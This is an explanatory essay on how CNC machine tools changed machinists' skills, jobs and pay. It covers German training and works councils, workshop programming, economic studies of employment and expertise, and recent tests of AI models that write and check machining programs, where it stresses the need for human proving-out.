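The supply of trained workers explains the German pattern more concretely than tradition does. A West German machinist normally served an apprenticeship of about three and a half years. It combined work in a company with classes at a vocational school and ended in an examination. The classes covered the mathematics and technical drawing that a part programmer also needs. An employer who bought a CNC machine could therefore expect many workers already on the shop floor to learn to program it. In Britain, fewer shop-floor workers had this training, and companies cut back on apprenticeships in the recession of the early 1980s, just as they were buying CNC machines.

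Martin and Beach found a similar difference among American machinists. Those who had started out learning on the job were less likely to be involved in programming. Most people in the study thought machinists needed some classes on basic topics as well as hands-on experience. Managers may also choose people who do well in class for programming, so the schooling may have helped partly by getting them noticed.

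Managers sometimes complain of a skill shortage when they lack a training program. In South Yorkshire, a shortage of suitable people cannot fully explain what happened. Burnes saw no general lack of workers who had CNC experience or could learn, and other companies nearby recruited or trained them without much trouble. He blamed the family firm's difficulties on its technical director.

The status of engineers mattered because they were the machinists' main rivals for the programming. Many German production engineers had served an apprenticeship before they studied engineering, and German foremen commonly held a master craftsman's qualification. They had learned the same trade as the machinists, which made it easier to pass programming back and forth. In Britain, shop-floor and office careers tended to separate earlier. Programmers were usually salaried staff and often belonged to a different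 union from the machinists, so deciding who wrote a program could become a dispute over which union's members did the work.

West German law also gave employees a say in such decisions through the works councils they elect, which now have rights over AI as well. Under the Works Constitution Act of 1972, an employer had to inform and consult the council about planned equipment and working methods. In all but the smallest workplaces, the employer also needed the council's consent to move an employee to a different pay grade. The council could not order a company to let machinists program, but if downgrading or dismissing skilled workers was slow and expensive, the employer had more reason to find a use for their skills.

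British unions had less influence than their membership suggests. Eight of Burnes's nine companies were unionized, but only one had a union that tried to influence how the company introduced CNC. Burnes thought that redundancies had discouraged the unions and that they knew too little about the machines. At the American carmaker that Hungwe studied, however, the union negotiated programming back from salaried staff. A union or a council could therefore help machinists get programming work, but only if it thought the work worth bargaining over.

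These influences are hard to separate because West Germany had all of them at once. Skilled apprentices, engineers with shop-floor experience and works councils probably strengthened one another. A British company that copied shop-floor programming without the training behind it might have had the same trouble as the family firm did in the 1970s.

### A lathe designed for the operator

Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology, thought the machines themselves should make better use of skill. OTA had concluded that nothing in automated technology made one way of organizing work "imperative", and quoted a 1982 article of his: "We are not compelled to follow the path we have followed so long". He meant the path of dividing work into ever smaller pieces until the remaining jobs were best automated. He wanted skill to develop into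 new forms as the machines changed.

In 1981 Rosenbrock proposed a flexible manufacturing system, a group of machine tools linked by computer, in which the operators would not be "subordinate to machines". His collaborators included Mike Cooley, an engineer who had been a union leader at Lucas Aerospace, and the psychologist Martin Corbett, who helped design the operator's job. Corbett's role was unusual because psychologists normally studied such jobs only after engineers had finished the machine. The group began with a CNC lathe.

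The lathe's software was meant to let the operator create a program at the machine. The computer would handle the geometry and suggest cutting conditions, which the operator could change. Bill needed that kind of freedom at the carmaker, where the chart gave too high a speed for a long, thin bar. The operator could also build up the program while making the first part, an idea borrowed from record-playback, but the result was a set of instructions the operator could read and edit.

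The team developed working software, and the European Community's ESPRIT research program then paid for a larger project on human-centred manufacturing. Its demonstration sites included the cable maker BICC and Rolls-Royce. The project developed a lathe controller, a shop-floor monitoring system and a module for making sketches. Such demonstrations could show that skilled people were able to work this way, but not that it would save an ordinary company money. The Manchester lathe did not become a standard product.

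Such a design also cannot guarantee the operator's authority. A manager could buy a human-centred lathe, have one setter write all the programs on it, and hire other people to load the bars. The design removes the technical excuse for dividing the work this way, since the operator no longer needs an office computer to do the calculations, but the other reasons remain.

### Workshop programming

In West Germany, machine-tool builders helped develop controls for the shop floor, with support from public research funds. They called the approach workshop-oriented programming, or WOP. The user described the shape of the part on a screen and chose the machining steps, and the control generated the code, so the user didn't have to type a line for each movement. A graphic simulation then showed the tool's path, so the user could catch some errors before the prove-out.

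Some controls also allowed parallel programming, writing the next program while the machine is cutting with the current one. Suppose the part that follows the 100 steel pins takes 45 minutes to program, and the pins take about an hour and three quarters to cut. If the control can't be programmed during cutting, the lathe stands idle for 45 minutes out of two and a half hours, or 30 percent of the time. Even a manager who didn't care who controlled the work would have a good reason to move the programming to an office. Parallel programming removes most of that idle time, provided the operator can also watch the pins being cut.

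Companies elsewhere were also selling easier programming. In 1981 the Japanese builder Yamazaki Mazak introduced a control that led the user through a program with on-screen questions, and American valve plants later bought machines that were easier to program. By April 1983 all seven of the Connecticut shops that OTA visited had some kind of programming system. Two of the largest used versions of APT, the language the Air Force had promoted. Others had products such as Prompt and Easy Cam, and the smallest shop, with ten employees, had bought its system only two months before. Small firms wanted quick, cheap programming, and they were a far larger market than the firms that wanted to protect machinists' skill.

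Simpler programming made it easier for operators, and everyone else, to write programs. A planner who had never run a lathe could describe a shape on a screen, and a company could use the same workshop system in its office. The planner would still lack knowledge of how a particular material or machine behaves, and the software supplied only part of that.

Woodworking adopted the same approach. According to the machinery dealer Hoechsmann, programmers at office workstations or outside firms had often written the code for CNC woodworking machines. Irregular parts were difficult to program this way because usually only the machine operator had the necessary knowledge, and the code often still needed improvement after test runs. In the early 1990s, the German manufacturer HOMAG started to develop woodWOP, a system that brought programming back to the machine. HOMAG kept adding functions, and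 planning offices began to use woodWOP as well.

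## Jobs, pay and hiring over forty years

Kelley's survey recorded who wrote the programs in American plants in the late 1980s, but it did not follow jobs over decades or count how many disappeared. Economists who studied longer periods reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile. They found that the average skill of machining work barely changed, that valve makers wanted more skill from their operators, and that the industries most exposed to CNC employed fewer production workers and more college graduates.

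### Fifty-seven machining jobs

In *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, Keefe (1991) followed 57 machining jobs in the American nonelectrical machinery industry, which makes products such as engines, pumps and machine tools. He used wage surveys of manufacturers from a 30-year period in which NC was spreading. Average skill either fell by 1 percent or did not change significantly, depending on how he measured it. If skill means training time and the average job takes two years to learn, a 1 percent fall is about one week of training.

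Keefe concluded that both of the main theories were wrong about this industry. The "post-industrialists", such as the sociologist Daniel Bell, had expected automation to replace repetitive work with more conceptual work. The "labor process" theorists, who followed Braverman, had expected deskilling. Average skill stayed flat over 30 years in a trade that Braverman himself had used as an example. That is hard to reconcile with his claim about the whole working class, or with the view that NC made the typical machine shop job more skilled.

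Job titles are a crude way of measuring changes in skill. In US government statistics of the 1970s, the single category of skilled machinist covered about 25 job titles, and the category for people who ran lathes and milling machines covered more than 60. Keefe's 57 jobs were a much finer division. But someone called a lathe operator might turn wheels by hand in one decade and edit programs in the next, and a measure of skill reflects that change only if it is based on the work rather than the title.

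### What valve makers wanted from operators

Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2005), in *How Does Information Technology Really Affect Productivity?*, studied a single industry, valve making, so that they could compare plants doing similar work. Valves control the flow of liquids and gases through pipes, and are made mostly by machining. The economists visited five plants and then surveyed 212 of the roughly 416 American valve plants with more than 20 employees. In 2002 and 2003, they asked managers how production had changed since 1997. The study appeared in a journal in 2007.

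The biggest time savings came in setup, the work of getting the machines ready for a new batch. At one plant that shared its records, the median setup took 495 minutes, while cutting a typical batch took only 46. Newer CNC machines were easier to program, and each could do the work of several older ones. At another plant, a product that had needed seven machines in 1980 needed two in 2002. Across the survey, plants that had reduced the number of machines for their main product typically cut a five-hour setup by about an hour and a half.

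A shorter setup helps small orders most, because the setup time is spread over fewer valves. Saving ninety minutes of setup saves 36 seconds per valve on a batch of 150 and 9 minutes per valve on a batch of 10. Bartel and her colleagues therefore expected plants with newer equipment to move from standard valves toward custom ones. Plants that bought new CNC machines or three-dimensional design software tended to report that catalog orders had become a smaller part of their business. Plants that linked their machines into flexible manufacturing systems tended to report the opposite, which the researchers had not predicted. Managers also had another reason to customize, since production of standard valves was moving to countries with lower wages.

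The change in products matters to the operator's job because long batches had probably contributed to the boredom that OTA found. An operator who makes ten valves of one kind and then sets up for another has less time to be bored and more decisions to make. One plant manager said the operator's skill was very important during setup, even on brand-new machines.

The surveyed plants also reported whether six skills had become more or less important for machine operators. For each skill, at least half said it had become more important. Plants that had adopted new equipment were more likely than others to say this about computer skills, programming and knowledge of cutting tools, with weaker evidence of a difference for problem-solving. The cutting-tool result is the most interesting because machinists had this knowledge long before computers. Easier programming evidently did not make it obsolete,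 although 12 percent of all the plants thought it had become less important.

These are managers' opinions about what they needed, not tests of what operators could do. By 1997 many of these plants had used CNC for years, so the survey mostly compares new computerized machines with older ones. Bartel and colleagues write that forty years earlier, highly skilled machinists made valves on manual tools, and that programmable setups had since become "as easy as touching computer screen interfaces". That seems closer to Braverman's account of deskilling than to upskilling. An operator in 2002 may have needed more skill than an operator in 1997 but still less than a machinist in 1960. Only 5 percent of the plants required their operators to have served an apprenticeship, while 71 percent asked for a high school diploma.

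Answers about skill also don't show how many operators a plant employed. A plant could require more skill from each operator than before while employing half as many.

### Measuring an industry's exposure

Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2025), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing*, tried to estimate how CNC affected the number of jobs. Comparing industries that bought many CNC machines with industries that bought few would have been misleading, because a struggling industry might buy the machines to cut costs and then lose jobs it would have lost anyway. There were also no annual figures on how many CNC machines each American industry used.

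They therefore estimated how much CNC each industry was likely to adopt, based on the kinds of tools it used before CNC spread, as recorded in a 1958 survey by *American Machinist*. Some types of tool were much easier to automate than others, so the types switched to CNC at different times. By 1985, CNC machines made up 95 percent of Japan's lathe exports but only half of its exports of boring, drilling and grinding machines. They did not make up half of Germany's mechanical press exports until 2010.

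The measure combines the two kinds of information:

E(j, t) = Σₖ s(j, k) × c(k, t)

Here E(j, t) is the exposure of industry j in year t, s(j, k) is the share of tool type k in the value of the industry's tools in 1958, and c(k, t) is the share of CNC machines in the value of exports of that type, added up from 1971 to year t. The sum runs over all tool types.

Suppose two hypothetical industries use only lathes and presses, in a year when CNC accounts for 50 percent of lathe exports and 10 percent of press exports. If lathes make up 60 percent of the first industry's tools, its exposure is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 percent. If they make up 35 percent of the second industry's tools, its exposure is 0.35 × 50 + 0.65 × 10 = 24 percent. The difference of 10 percentage points comes entirely from the mix of tools each industry had in 1958.

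That is also roughly the actual difference between the aircraft and motor vehicle industries in 1990. Aircraft plants relied on boring and milling machines, which switched to numerical control early, while carmakers relied more on types that switched late.

The economists used exports from Japan, Germany and Italy to reduce the influence of American manufacturers' own plans on their measure of exposure. This works only partly, because the United States bought about 40 percent of Japan's machine tool exports. The economists reply that Japanese builders designed their machines first for customers at home. The measure is a reasonable guide to which industries adopted CNC, though it does not count the machines in use. In the few years for which the economists could compare exposure with use, exposure had a correlation of 0.74 with the share of CNC in an industry's tools and 0.54 with the share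 of its workers in plants that had CNC.

### Production workers and graduates

The fullest results are in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, a working paper by Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022, revised June 2024). It follows seven metalworking industries from 1968 to 2007 and compares each with its own past, after allowing for changes that affected all seven in the same year. An industry with 10 points more exposure had 12 log points fewer production workers and 17 log points more college graduates.

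A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of a quantity. For small changes it is almost the same as a percentage, but the difference grows as the changes get larger. A change of x log points equals a change of 100 × (e^(x/100) − 1) percent, so a fall of 12 log points is a fall of about 11.3 percent, and a rise of 17 is a rise of about 18.5 percent.

*When computers took over the factory floor* (McEwen, 2025), a release from the university where Clingingsmith teaches, gives the main figures from the published version. The table compares them with those in the two earlier drafts. All the figures are for 10 points more exposure. The drafts' figures for education groups and the 2022 figure for total employment cover only men.

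| | October 2022 draft | 2024 draft, log points | 2024 draft, converted to percent | Published version, from McEwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | +20% | +9 | +9% | +7% |
| Production workers | −7% | −12 | −11% | −12% |
| Workers without a high school diploma | −8% | −23 | −21% | −24% |
| High school graduates | −7% | −15 | −14% | – |
| College graduates | +86% | +17 | +18% | +17% |
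| Total employment | +25% | −6, not significant | −6% | – |

The published version's results are similar to those from 2024, except for a somewhat smaller gain in productivity. McEwen presents the figures as percentages, but they are so close to the log points that they are probably log points. If so, the fall among workers without a diploma was about 21 percent rather than 24.

The estimate for total employment changed much more. In the October 2022 draft of *Automation After the Assembly Line*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) reported that total employment rose by 25 percent, and the NBER summary repeated this figure. In 2024 they reported a small fall that they could not distinguish from no change. A change of data source may explain part of the difference. In 2022 they counted total employment from a household survey, because the census of manufacturers leaves out headquarters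 and support offices, where many of the new graduates might work. In 2024 they used the census. The change of source cannot explain all of the difference, because both drafts counted graduates from the household survey and the graduates' gain still shrank from 86 percent to about 18 percent.

The total also depends heavily on which industries the comparison includes. In the 2024 draft, leaving out precision mechanisms, the most exposed industry, turned the small fall into a significant one of about 19 percent. In the 2022 draft, adding non-metalworking industries to the comparison reduced the gain to zero. So the 25 percent figure should no longer count as evidence that CNC created jobs overall, and the later figures do not establish how many it removed.

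The fall in production workers appears in every version of the analysis the economists tried, which makes it much more reliable than two of their other findings. With 10 points more exposure, the labor share (the part of an industry's value added that goes to wages and salaries) was 1.6 points lower, against an average of 41 percent. This link disappears when the economists account for import competition or for the age and race of the workforce. The gain for college graduates disappears when they leave out precision mechanisms.

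Seven industries are also a small sample, even with 40 years of figures for each. The aircraft industry is a particular worry because it was highly exposed to CNC and also depended on military orders. Its investment jumped during the Vietnam War, and employment in the more exposed industries was already falling around 1970, before CNC had spread. The economists repeated their calculations without precision mechanisms and without motor vehicles, but not without aircraft.

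### Where the workers went

Union members, who made up 45 percent of workers in these industries in the early 1970s, seem to have escaped the losses. With 10 points more exposure, the number of non-union workers fell by 16 log points, or about 15 percent, while the number of union members did not change. Boustan and colleagues could not tell whether unionized firms had been slower to buy CNC machines or had bought them and kept their workers. They lean toward the view that the firms kept their workers, and cite General Motors' plant in Linden, New Jersey. When the company planned to bring in CNC machines there in 1984, the union accepted them in return for job guarantees and buyouts.

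A buyout protects the worker who takes it but still eliminates the job, so union employment should have fallen if unions had relied mainly on buyouts. The estimate for union members is also very uncertain, with a margin of error of about 16 log points in either direction. Union members may therefore have lost jobs at nearly the same rate as everyone else. The 2022 draft had found that union employment rose, so the estimates consistently suggest that unions helped, but they differ on the size of the effect.

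The economists compared changes in employment between 1970 and 2000 across 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. In zones where exposure rose by 3 points more, the share of the population working in metal manufacturing fell by 3.2 points more. But the share working in manufacturing of any kind fell by only about 0.35 points more, and there was no detectable change in total employment. Factories that worked in other materials took on more people, and wholesale and retail trade took on more men. CNC came to wood and plastics decades later than to metal, so these industries could still offer jobs.

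This was a better outcome than American research has found for industrial robots, which reduced total employment in the places most exposed to them. But the comparison measures employment by place, so it can miss what happens to individual workers. If a 55-year-old machinist never works again and a plastics factory hires a 20-year-old, local employment is unchanged. Clingingsmith told McEwen that people who lose a good job "can end up on a lower trajectory—even if you adapt." He also doubted that workers facing AI would have the strong unions and unaffected industries that machinists could turn to.

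Some metalworkers went back to school. Among men without a bachelor's degree whose current or last job was in one of the seven industries, about 5 percent were enrolled in college in a typical year, and a 10-point increase in exposure raised that share by 2.5 points. Colleges also expanded, and the number of degrees and certificates in CNC-related subjects grew rapidly between 1970 and 1980. But retraining was too rare to offset the job losses. According to the calculation in the 2022 draft, for every 100 high school graduates in an industry, 7 lost their jobs and about 2 enrolled in college. The gap would be wider with the larger losses estimated in the 2024 draft. Many of the additional college graduates were therefore probably new to the industry.

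### The same average with half the jobs

An invented shop shows how all these findings could be true at once. It starts with eight machinists, whose job is at skill level 5, and two machine tenders, who load and watch the machines and whose job is at level 2. Some years after buying CNC machines, the shop has three machinists, who now also write programs and whose job is at level 6, and the same two tenders.

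| | Before CNC | After CNC |
|---|---|---|
| Machinists | 8 at level 5 | 3 at level 6 |
| Machine tenders | 2 at level 2 | 2 at level 2 |
| Total jobs | 10 | 5 |
| Average skill | (8 × 5 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 4.4 | (3 × 6 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 4.4 |

The average job level stayed the same because two changes cancelled out. Machinists fell from 80 to 60 percent of the workforce, and since their job had been 3 levels above the tenders', this composition effect lowered the average by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The machinists' own job rose by one level, which, at their new 60 percent share, raised the average by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

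Keefe's method would show no change in this shop. A manager answering the valve survey would report, correctly, that the machinists needed more skill. Boustan and her colleagues would count five fewer production workers. If the shop also hired an engineer to look after its more complex programs, they would count one more college graduate, but Keefe's average for the machining jobs would still be 4.4.

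The example also helps explain Keefe's results. Boustan and colleagues summarize his article as saying that shops adopting CNC replaced skilled workers such as machinists with unskilled ones such as machine tenders. That sounds like deskilling, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in average skill of 1 percent at most. But in the invented shop, tenders rose from 20 to 40 percent of the workforce without the shop hiring any. Their 2022 draft also quotes Keefe as finding that CNC replaced the semi-skilled job of machine operator as well as the skilled jobs of setting up machines. Losing jobs near both the middle and the top of the skill range could also leave the average nearly unchanged.

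The average skill per job can stay the same while the total skill an employer pays for changes a lot. The ten jobs in the shop add up to 44 units of skill, and the five that remain add up to 22. If pay is proportional to skill and the shop still makes as many parts, its wage bill has halved. The fall in the labor share suggests that real industries have also saved on wages, but much less.

The invented shop shows that the findings could all be true, but it isn't evidence that they fit together in this way. The 30 years Keefe studied ended before the valve survey's period began, so skill may have stayed flat while offices wrote most of the programs, then risen when controls became easy enough for operators to use. Choosing between these accounts would require records of who wrote the programs in the same plants over the whole period, which none of the three studies collected.

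The five missing jobs may reflect retirements rather than dismissals. The family firm in South Yorkshire, for example, expected its first CNC lathe to replace four turners who were about to retire. In such cases the loss falls on young people who would have become machinists, and counts of displaced workers do not include them.

### Removing the simple tasks or the expert ones

The three remaining machinists have a harder job than before, but we can't predict their pay from that alone. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, theorize that pay depends on which tasks automation removes. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some needing more expertise than others. When automation removes the simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise on average, so fewer people are qualified to do it and those who are can earn more. When automation removes the expert tasks, more people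 can do the remaining work, so less expert workers enter the occupation and its pay falls.

In the lecture *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, Autor and Thompson (2024) compared crossing guards with air traffic controllers in the United States. Both prevent collisions, but the median guard earned $36,370 a year and the median controller $137,380. The difference depends on how scarce the expertise is rather than how much the work matters, since most adults could learn the guard's job quickly.

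MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* describes one of Autor and Thompson's cases, in which computers took over many of the tasks of bookkeepers and accounting clerks between 1980 and 2018. Employment in these jobs fell by a third, but real hourly pay rose by nearly 40 percent. According to Autor and Thompson, the computers had removed the simpler parts of the work. A study that looked only at employment would have reached the opposite conclusion about how bookkeepers fared from one that looked only at pay.

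Numerical control could raise or lower the expertise a machinist's job requires. Suppose that making a part involves four tasks, rated by the expertise they need: loading the metal (1), measuring (3), guiding the cut (5) and planning the job (7). The controller takes over the guiding, but the employer decides what happens to the other three tasks. In the table, planning rises to 8 when the machinist has to write the plan as a program, on the assumption that this makes it a little harder.

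| Arrangement | Tasks in the machinist's job | Average expertise |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | Load 1, measure 3, guide 5, plan 7 | 4 |
| CNC, with office programming | Load 1, measure 3 | 2 |
| CNC, with the machinist programming | Load 1, measure 3, plan and program 8 | 4 |
| CNC, with the machinist programming and a tender loading | Measure 3, plan and program 8 | 5.5 |

In the second row, the theory predicts lower pay and more people who can do the job. The Connecticut owners described this when they said NC let them manage with less skilled workers. In the last row, it predicts higher pay and fewer qualified people, as in the shops Kuttner described, where an experienced machinist planned the whole process. The machine removes only the guiding in both rows, and the other differences arise because an employer decides to give tasks to the office or to a tender. Autor and Thompson's theory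 is about tasks that automation takes away, but a machinist who loses the planning to an office is in the same position as one who loses it to a computer. To that extent, the theory is compatible with Braverman's argument about managers.

The same task can also be expert work in one job and simple work in another, a point central to Autor and Thompson's argument. Choosing the speed and feed may be the hardest task for an operator who loads and watches a lathe, but one of the easier ones for a toolmaker who plans parts for a five-axis machine. Software that chose speeds and feeds reliably would therefore lower the expertise the operator needs and raise the average expertise of the toolmaker's remaining tasks. People could disagree about whether such software deskills machinists because they have different machinists in mind.

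The evidence on pay from CNC fits this theory only in part. In the 2022 draft, Boustan and colleagues found that a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a 6 percent fall in the annual earnings of men without a high school diploma. Employment in this group fell too, whereas more people should have entered these jobs as pay fell if CNC had simply made the work easier. Employers apparently wanted less of this labor. The expertise a job requires affects who can compete for it, but the number of jobs also depends on how many parts customers order and how many people it takes to make them. The earnings figures cover all men aged 18 to 65 without a diploma in the seven industries, not just machinists, and they come from the draft whose employment estimates later changed substantially.

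New tasks can also raise pay. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, argue that new kinds of work create new areas of expertise for which employers pay a premium. Part programming was this kind of work in the 1950s. Machinists could earn the premium only if they were allowed to do the programming, which helps explain why the unions at Ford and at Hungwe's carmaker fought for that work.

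In the best-paid arrangement in the table, the machinist has to plan and program, but the tender who loads the machine gets little practice at either. A shop might not notice this weakness for years. Mark, at the carmaker, had been an operator for about ten years before he needed the formula for threading. If a shop has only tenders like him to promote when its three machinists retire, it will have to train them or hire from outside, and other shops may have stopped training machinists too.

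## AI that writes machining programs

In May 2025 American employers had about six CNC operators for every CNC programmer, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The programmers' median wage was about a third higher than the operators'.

| Occupation | Jobs | Median hourly wage | Mean annual wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists | 287,050 | $28.24 | $59,320 |
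| CNC tool operators | 169,450 | $24.37 | $54,320 |
| CNC tool programmers | 28,500 | $32.75 | $72,210 |

These counts do not show who writes the programs in any particular shop. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts machinists in the two CNC groups only if they mainly program or run CNC machines, so people in the first row may still write some programs. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* defines programmers to include people who also set up and run machines. The operators counted in the May 2021 edition cut plastic, wood and stone as well as metal. The survey leaves out the self-employed, such as a shop owner who does the programming.

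Multiplying jobs by mean pay gives a wage bill of about $28 billion for the three groups, and programmers receive about 7 percent of it. Software that only replaced programmers would therefore save employers fairly little. Software could save them much more if it also reduced the time machines sit idle for lack of programs, or let operators do work that now needs a machinist.

### From a computer model to a tool path

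Part programmers now usually start from a 3D model of the part. Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software calculates the tool's path from the model, which spares the programmer most of the arithmetic that early NC required.

Suppose the part has a pocket, a flat-bottomed hollow, 3 inches by 2, and the programmer picks a cutter half an inch across. The center of the cutter has to stay a quarter inch from every wall, so the outermost loop of its path measures 2.5 inches by 1.5. With loops 0.2 inch apart, the next three measure 2.1 by 1.1, 1.7 by 0.7 and 1.3 by 0.3, and the four together clear the whole floor. If the pocket is an inch deep and the cutter goes down a quarter inch at a time, the software repeats the loops at four levels. A program called a post-processor then translates the path into the codes that a particular machine accepts.

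The programmer still has to choose the cutter. A half-inch round tool leaves corners with a quarter-inch radius. If the drawing calls for an eighth-inch radius, the corners need a cutter no more than a quarter inch across, and a quarter-inch cutter bends 16 times as much as a half-inch one of the same length under the same force. The programmer also chooses the operations and their order, the speeds and feeds, and the sides from which to cut. Each of these choices depends on how the machine will hold the part, since a vise that grips two sides of a block keeps the tool away from them. *MillBill* (2026), a paper on an AI system for this work, notes that engineers have tried for decades to automate the whole sequence of decisions, but shops still rely on human experts.

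### Asking a chatbot for the code

Some researchers have asked language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to write the machine code directly. *GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) tested four models, all small or old by today's standards, on six simple shapes such as a square, a circle and a grid of holes. Given a request in ordinary prose, the better models succeeded about 80 percent of the time. Results improved when software first sorted the request into a fixed list of dimensions, depths and speeds, and asked the user for anything missing. The success rate was then 100 percent on most tasks.

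Success here meant passing the system's own checks, and nobody tested the programs by cutting metal. One check tested for rapid moves while the tool was in the material. Another compared the tool's path with the path the user had described, but only in the two horizontal directions, so it could not have detected a pocket that was too deep.

Šket, Potočnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining*, used a single test part, a 150-millimeter cube with five holes and a top face to mill flat. In simulation, GPT-3.5's code drove the tool into the workpiece and left some of the milling undone, while the newer GPT-4o's code produced the right part. They then planted three errors in a correct program: they removed the command that starts the spindle, changed a cutting move to a rapid one, and set the speed to 716,000 revolutions a minute instead of 7,160.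 GPT-3.5 reported no errors, but GPT-4o found and corrected all three.

For *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca in Romania milled three aluminum car parts with a program from commercial CAM software. They then asked ChatGPT 4.0 to rewrite the program for better quality and a shorter cycle, and milled three more parts with the new version. It left out the code for the pocket, which was 31 percent of the original program, so the second three parts were rejects.

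The rewrite also dropped the command that corrects for the length of each tool. Tools stick out from the spindle by different amounts, and without the correction the controller may drive a long one into the part. The researchers put the command back before they ran the program, because otherwise the tool would have broken.

The paper reports a shorter cycle and a much smoother surface, with roughness down from 0.68 to 0.11 micrometers. But the drawing allowed 3.2 micrometers, so the original parts were already smoother than required, and part of the time saved came from not cutting the pocket. The researchers suggest that the model was biased toward short answers, but they could not test this with one model and one request, and the request did not tell the model to keep every feature. The model was also far older than those in the latest research, so the experiment is better evidence of what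 a person has to catch than of what AI can do now.

### Planning the whole part

A larger study, *CNCGEN* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026), generated about 50,000 artificial milling jobs, trained a new model on most of them, and tested it on 800 records of real jobs from laboratory milling machines. The AI takes a computer model of the part, chooses the operations and produces the tool paths. A simulation then calculated which material those paths would remove.

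Their main measure, F1, combines two shares: how much of the removed material should have gone (P), and how much of the material that should have gone was removed (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score was 0.90 on the artificial jobs and 0.81 on the real ones, where the paths left about 18 percent of the unwanted material in place. The remaining errors were mostly in narrow chamfers, sloping features and overlapping pockets. The overlap between the finished shape and the intended one was 93 percent, but this measure is generous. If a job removes a fifth of a block, a program that cuts nothing scores 80 percent. The simulation divided space into 4-millimeter cells, which are far too coarse to show whether a part would meet its tolerances.

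Zhou and colleagues removed the part of the model that adjusts each path to the material left by earlier cuts. On the artificial jobs, the share of exactly correct operation sequences hardly changed, from 82.9 to 82.6 percent, but F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.31. A correct list of operations was therefore not enough to make the part, which bears on the old division between planning and cutting. The engineers whom Martin and Beach tested similarly wrote fluent programs that lacked practical details.

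*MillBill* instead let a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, revise the operations, tools, speeds and feeds, while ordinary software calculated the paths, simulated the cut and reported errors back to the model for up to two more attempts. The test used 100 parts from a public library, 90 of which had to be cut from more than one side. For comparison, other language models wrote all the geometry and code themselves. The table gives the average share of each part's surface in simulation.

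| Method | Within 0.1 mm | Cut too deep | Material left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| MillBill without its language model | 97.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra writing the code | 94.3% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 writing the code | 83.0% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B writing the code | 7.9% | 39.0% | 53.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's score is impressive for a general-purpose model with a budget of $2 per part and no feedback from the simulator. MillBill's first attempts averaged 95.6 percent, so more than half of its lead came from being able to try again. With a tolerance of 0.05 millimeters, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead. But its average includes some complete failures, such as a part on which only 1.1 percent of the surface came out right. The models that wrote their own code mostly went wrong when they had to turn the part on its side or allow for the size of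 the tool.

MillBill did almost as well without its language model. It started from a standard plan that the researchers had written into ordinary software, along with rules for choosing tools and speeds. The plan begins with the reference surfaces, followed by the rough cuts, the finishing cuts and the holes. A machinist follows much the same order when planning the steel pin by hand. If shops adopt systems like this, much of the judgment that NC moved from the shop floor to the programming office will move again, to the people who write the software.

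These percentages also do not measure how many parts a shop could sell. A part with 97.4 percent of its surface in tolerance is scrap if the rest includes the hole for a bearing. In one case, removing an edge-smoothing step raised MillBill's score from 92.5 to 99.9 percent, even though the software had skipped milling some rounded edges because it had no method for it. The simulation left out clamps, vibration, tool wear, tool bending and thread cutting. It therefore would not have shown the problem Bill diagnosed at the carmaker, a long, thin bar with too little support.

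Suppliers are more confident about automation, and they have products to sell. *The Next Evolution of CAM* (Conigliaro, 2026), written for the CAM company Mastercam, claims that the industry is moving toward "automation-first" programming. CloudNC's *Can I use ChatGPT for generating G-code?* warns that a chatbot can write plausible code but cannot reliably prove that it is safe for a given machine. CloudNC sells a competing product, but the Romanian experiment supports the warning.

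### Who proves out the program

There is little evidence yet on how an ordinary shop proves out an AI-written program. In the Romanian experiment the researchers did the checking themselves, and the other studies tested programs only in simulation.

Some errors are easy to find before cutting. For example, anyone who compares a simulated part with its drawing should notice a missing pocket. Other errors are not in the program. Yeonseok Lee's *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) points out that a sound tool path can still cause a collision if someone has changed the clamps or the size of the raw block. Lee wants separate software to prove, after the AI has written the code, that nothing will collide. Such a proof would be valuable, but it can only cover the machine as described. If the description puts a clamp an inch from where it really is, the tool could still hit the clamp.

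The controller also holds information that the program relies on. Suppose the program calls for the stored length of tool 3, but the operator has entered 4.25 inches instead of 5.25. The tool will go an inch too deep even though the code is correct. Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025), in *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, note that earlier AI checkers mainly examined the written program. They propose a model that also reads the machine's screen, which displays its status and errors.

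The person at the machine therefore needs to understand the drawing, check how the part is held, measure the tools actually in the machine, and recognize a bad cut by its sound in time to use the override or stop. Knowing the code helps, but machinists already needed most of these skills before NC.

A rough calculation shows why this knowledge is worth paying for. Suppose a program takes 45 minutes to write without AI, and 20 minutes to request and check with it. The 25 minutes saved are worth about $13.65 at the median wage. If a crash costs $5,000, one extra crash in every 370 or so programs cancels the whole saving. Shorter waits for programs would make AI worth more than this, but a shop that skimps on checking to save a few more minutes will probably lose more than it saves.

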